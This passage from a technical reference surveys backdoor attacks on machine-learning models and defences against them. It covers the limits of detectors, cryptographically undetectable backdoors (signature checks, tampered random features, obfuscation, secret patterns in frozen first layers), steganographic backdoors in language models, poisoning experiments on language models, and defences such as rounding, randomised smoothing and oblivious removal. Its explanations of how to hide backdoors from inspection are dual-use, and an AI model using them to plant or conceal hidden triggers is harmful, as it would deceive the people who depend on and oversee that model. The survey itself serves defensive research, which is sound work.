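Every successful detector relies on an assumption about triggers or clean data, even if its designers do not state it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about defences that look for poisoned examples in training data. Some of these defences assume that triggered and clean examples have clearly different activations, and others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. An attacker can design a backdoor that violates either assumption.

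Khaddaj and colleagues showed how ordinary a trigger can be by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. The poisoned pictures were still plausible, correctly labeled photographs of cats. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to classify it as a cat. Natural trojans, which TrojAI also studied, need no poisoned data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor.

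Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions, nothing separates a trigger from any other feature a model has learned. Their defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one whose examples change the model most, because any stronger feature would make a better trigger. The company cannot apply this defence without the training data, but it can ask what its own detector assumes.

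Some researchers state their assumptions. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes that the defender knows a few general types of trigger in advance, and it considers attacks that use patches, blended images, filters, warping and invisible patterns. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) acknowledges that the set of possible backdoor distributions is open-ended, so no experiment could cover it, and that someone may find a better way to evade its detector. Researchers can keep a promise to catch one stated type of trigger, but the company cannot confirm that its attacker used that type.

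## Backdoors hidden by cryptography, and defences that do not need detection

The limits in the previous section apply to detectors that must work against every backdoor. Cryptographers have also designed particular backdoors that no practical examination of a model can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan. It can sell this service to applicants while the model still appears accurate in the bank's tests.

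### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model that is equally likely to come from an honest training procedure or from a backdoored version of it. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure produced the model with noticeably better than 50% accuracy. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every possible key. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable in this sense therefore assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

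A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test, however long it runs, can tell backdoored models from honest ones much better than guessing. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of models is ε, the best possible test is right with probability ½ + ε/2, so a distance of 0.03 allows an accuracy of 51.5%.

Both definitions depend on what the tester can see, and white-box undetectability is much harder to achieve than black-box. Both also compare the backdoored model with a model produced by one particular honest training procedure. If nobody trains models that way, the proof has little bearing on the models people use.

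### Backdoors that check a signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently forge a valid signature, even after seeing many genuine ones.

In the black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor decides the output; otherwise, the model answers exactly as the original would. A user who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Blocking known triggers doesn't help much, because the attacker can sign a new one for every input.

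Users who have the weights might find the signature check by inspecting the network closely, because the construction doesn't hide it. Even then, they could not create a trigger, but they could recognise one when it arrived, since checking a signature takes only the public key.

The white-box constructions from 2022 hide the backdoor from users who can see every weight, but they cover only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. In one type, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes a cosine. The attacker trains the network honestly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones, yet adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the answer. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an input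 both with and without the key added can find the key by subtraction.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The supplier trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A backdoor added before the obfuscation is undetectable, and seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

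An attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of a number. Text has no equivalent of these digits, so the construction for language models relies on steganography, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text.

The proof holds only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have a reason to do so, because obfuscation protects trade secrets and private training data. But suppliers of open-weight models do not normally obfuscate their networks, and the known methods are far too slow for large ones. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

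### Backdoors that no test can find

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, removed the need for obfuscation and proved a stronger kind of undetectability. Their backdoored networks are statistically close to honest ones even when the tester sees all the weights. The proof has three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It compresses the n numbers in the input into a much smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
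- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, which means that none of them can compress its input.
- The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker's key is a pattern z, made up of 1s and −1s, that the first layer A maps almost to zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network gives almost the same output for both. Random matrices that compress this much have such patterns even when nobody plants one, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker knows one because they chose the pattern and the matrix together.

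This backdoor lets an attacker change an input in a way that should alter the network's output but doesn't. Unlike the other backdoors in this reference, it does not let the attacker choose the output. It could still do harm in a system that compares a network's outputs to decide whether two files match. It could also let honest developers prove that they trained a model, since nobody else could produce the pattern.

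If a network's first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance between honest and backdoored networks is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 1,000, the distance is about 0.03. That is small, but Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size, so the backdoor falls short of the usual cryptographic standard.

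Their demonstration compressed pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which the same formula gives a distance of 0.57. If that were the exact distance, which the team has not calculated, the best test would be right 79% of the time. The network produced embeddings, and a picture of an ankle boot was closer to its altered version than to another ankle boot. The team did not build a classifier because ten classes would have required a later layer that compresses, which would violate the second condition.

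They also tested how well three search algorithms could find a pattern without the key. For a layer that compressed 100 numbers into 10, the secret pattern gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern the algorithms found gave 0.03. The proof of statistical closeness doesn't cover backdoors this strong, but the team thinks it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them.

The random Fourier backdoor from 2022 is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over attackers who lack the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

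### How far the results reach

| Construction | Networks covered | What the user may inspect | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | All efficient ones |
| Tampered random numbers (2022) | Two types with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | All efficient ones |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Networks that honest suppliers also obfuscate | Weights | All efficient ones |
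| Secret pattern (2026) | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Weights | All, apart from a small advantage |

A company that uses a classifier through an API should take the signature construction in the first row seriously, since it applies to any classifier and its designers think it could work in practice. The other three rows don't describe the models companies usually download. Language models learn their first layer during training, and many of their later layers compress, so they don't meet two of the three conditions in the 2026 proof.

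Other work comes closer to those models but proves less. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two papers from May 2026 on hiding backdoors in modern image classifiers. One is *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, whose guarantee holds only against efficient tests. The other reports that its backdoor survived several defences in experiments. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They claim that users cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can detect the circuits.

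Cryptographic backdoors also require more control than many attackers have. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. Attackers therefore cannot install a backdoor this way if its rule is too hard to learn.

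Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 other lists, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled lists reached 85% to 93%. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, attacker and defender both stayed at about 50% accuracy, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

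An outsider who posts poisoned text on web pages is therefore unlikely to plant a cryptographic backdoor. A supplier could, because it chooses the random numbers and can edit the weights directly. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who also tailor the training inputs to a secret key.

Kaneko's result depends on learning from labelled triggers. The company has none, so the result does not show that it could find a poisoned backdoor. The result would become useful after an attack, once the company had collected enough triggered inputs to train a filter. Users can sometimes generate their own examples by trigger inversion. In one test, where the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear, inversion produced good enough examples for up to eight strings but usually not for ten. That search relied on knowing the attacker's output.

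### Noticing a trigger when it arrives

A backdoor that nobody can find in the model may still be noticeable when someone triggers it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the 2022 proofs concern users who must extract the trigger from the model, not users who already have an input that contains it.

Suppose the model approves a request to the bank for $20,013.37. The bank can round the amount to $20,000 and run the model again. If the last digits contained a signature, rounding destroys it, and the model gives its ordinary answer. If that answer is a refusal, the bank has reason to investigate. STRIP would miss this trigger, because changing the rest of the input also makes the signature invalid. An attacker could use an error-correcting code to let the signature survive small changes, and the bank would then have to round more coarsely.

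The 2026 backdoor may be easier to notice if the attacker sends the company both versions of an input. The company could save the network's outputs and look for two different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Checking every pair among 10,000 inputs takes about 50 million comparisons, which is feasible. Because nobody can efficiently find such a pair without the key, even one would be strong evidence of a backdoor, and the difference between the two inputs would reveal the key.

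These checks depend on the user knowing what kind of backdoor to expect. For general circuits, efficient detection can fail even when the user has the trigger, as explained in the previous section.

### Averaging over altered inputs

A user who cannot detect a backdoor can still try to make it harmless. One way is to require the supplier to prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure. This adds considerably to the supplier's work, and the user must also make sure that the random numbers used in training are truly random. A company that downloads a finished model cannot use this defence.

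Further training on clean data might also disrupt a backdoor. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes. The new network needs only one extra layer and is at most a constant factor larger. The company would at least notice that its training had no effect.

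The same 2022 paper proposes a defence for use while the model is running. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's outputs, a method called randomised smoothing. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The averaged outputs for two inputs a distance Δ apart can then differ by at most

2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If a trigger changes the input by a tenth of σ, it can move the averaged output by at most 0.04. A trigger as large as σ can move it by 0.38, and one three times as large by 0.87. The bound holds for every model, so the user doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor.

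More noise protects against larger triggers but blurs real differences between inputs. The averaged model stays accurate only if the true answers change gradually with the input, which the user can check on labelled examples. An attacker who knows σ can choose a larger trigger. The method suits photographs and measurements better than text.

Another weakness of smoothing is that it ensures only that similar inputs get similar answers, which could all be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that screens tax returns and always clears those from a secret list of people. If the model also clears every return that closely resembles one of theirs, adding noise to their returns does not change the answer. The affected returns are such a small share of the total that the model still looks accurate.

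### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The method in the 2024 paper avoids this problem by querying the model at random points across the range of inputs. An attacker can corrupt every answer near one chosen input, but cannot corrupt a large share of all answers without making the model visibly inaccurate. If the true answers follow a known type of pattern, the user can work out the right answer for a given input from the model's answers at the random points. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone needing to see them.

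Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b) between 0 and 10, and the true answer is 10 + 3a + 2b. The user knows the answer is linear but doesn't know the formula. The user wants to check the input (2, 3), for which the right answer is 22. A backdoor makes the model answer 90 there and at nearby points.

1. Choose a random point in the square.
2. Draw a line from (2, 3) through that point and choose another random point on the same side of the line.
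3. Ask the model for its answers at both points, but not at (2, 3).
4. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so extend the two answers back to (2, 3).
5. Repeat with new random points and take the median of the results.

| Points queried | Model's answers | Extended back to (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) and (8, 6) | 38 and 46 | 22 |
| (3, 6) and (4, 9) | 31 and 40 | 22 |
| (5, 2) and (8, 1) | 29 and 60 | −2 |

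In the first row, the answer rises by 8 between the two points. The nearer point is two such steps from (2, 3), so the result is 38 − 16 = 22. In the last row, the model's answer at (8, 1) is wrong and should be 36, but the median of the three results is still 22.

If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, it answers correctly at both points on at least 90% of lines. With 15 lines, or 30 queries, the median is wrong at most about once in 30,000 tries. This holds even if the attacker chose the input, as long as each of the two points on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square. For that, the user must choose the second point more often from the far end of the line than from the near end.

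When each input contains more numbers, both points tend to lie even further away. With 100 numbers, half of such points are more than 99% of the way to the edge. Extending a line that far magnifies small errors, so the basic theorem requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept, where n is how many numbers each input contains. If n is 100, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a model that is usually accurate to within 1/2,000.

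Within that margin, the attacker can still control where the answer falls. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer up or down, but it requires labelled examples whose errors are random, not malicious.

The method also works for two broader classes of function.

| True answers are close to | What the user gets | What the user needs besides the model |
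|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One corrected answer at a time | Inputs spread evenly over a known region without dents or holes |
| A polynomial of degree d | One corrected answer at a time | The same, and a much more accurate model |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function | A complete clean model | Evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs; labelled examples |

For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the user queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through them. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 variables.

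A Fourier-heavy function takes yes-or-no inputs and is a weighted sum of parities, with no very small weights. Each parity depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy. The user queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, discards the model's weights for them, and estimates new ones from trusted labelled examples. The result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier provided, so the backdoor has no influence on it. But the suspect model must be extremely accurate. For decision trees of depth 6 with 64 inputs, the theorem holds only if the model makes at most one error in about 147,000 predictions.

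In all three cases, the user can check the model's overall accuracy on labelled examples but must largely take the type of function on trust. The user needs only black-box access, and the attacker may choose the triggered input. This fits the company's situation better than the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the trigger is random.

Removal is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. Fitting a linear function of 1,000 numbers from scratch takes on the order of 1,000 labelled examples, whereas the basic method needs only those used to check accuracy. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the true answers follow no pattern, removal takes about as much data as learning from scratch, because the correct answers for some inputs don't help predict the others. The right answers for photographs and customers' questions surely follow patterns, but nobody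 has shown that they fit any of these three classes. Such inputs are also far from evenly distributed.
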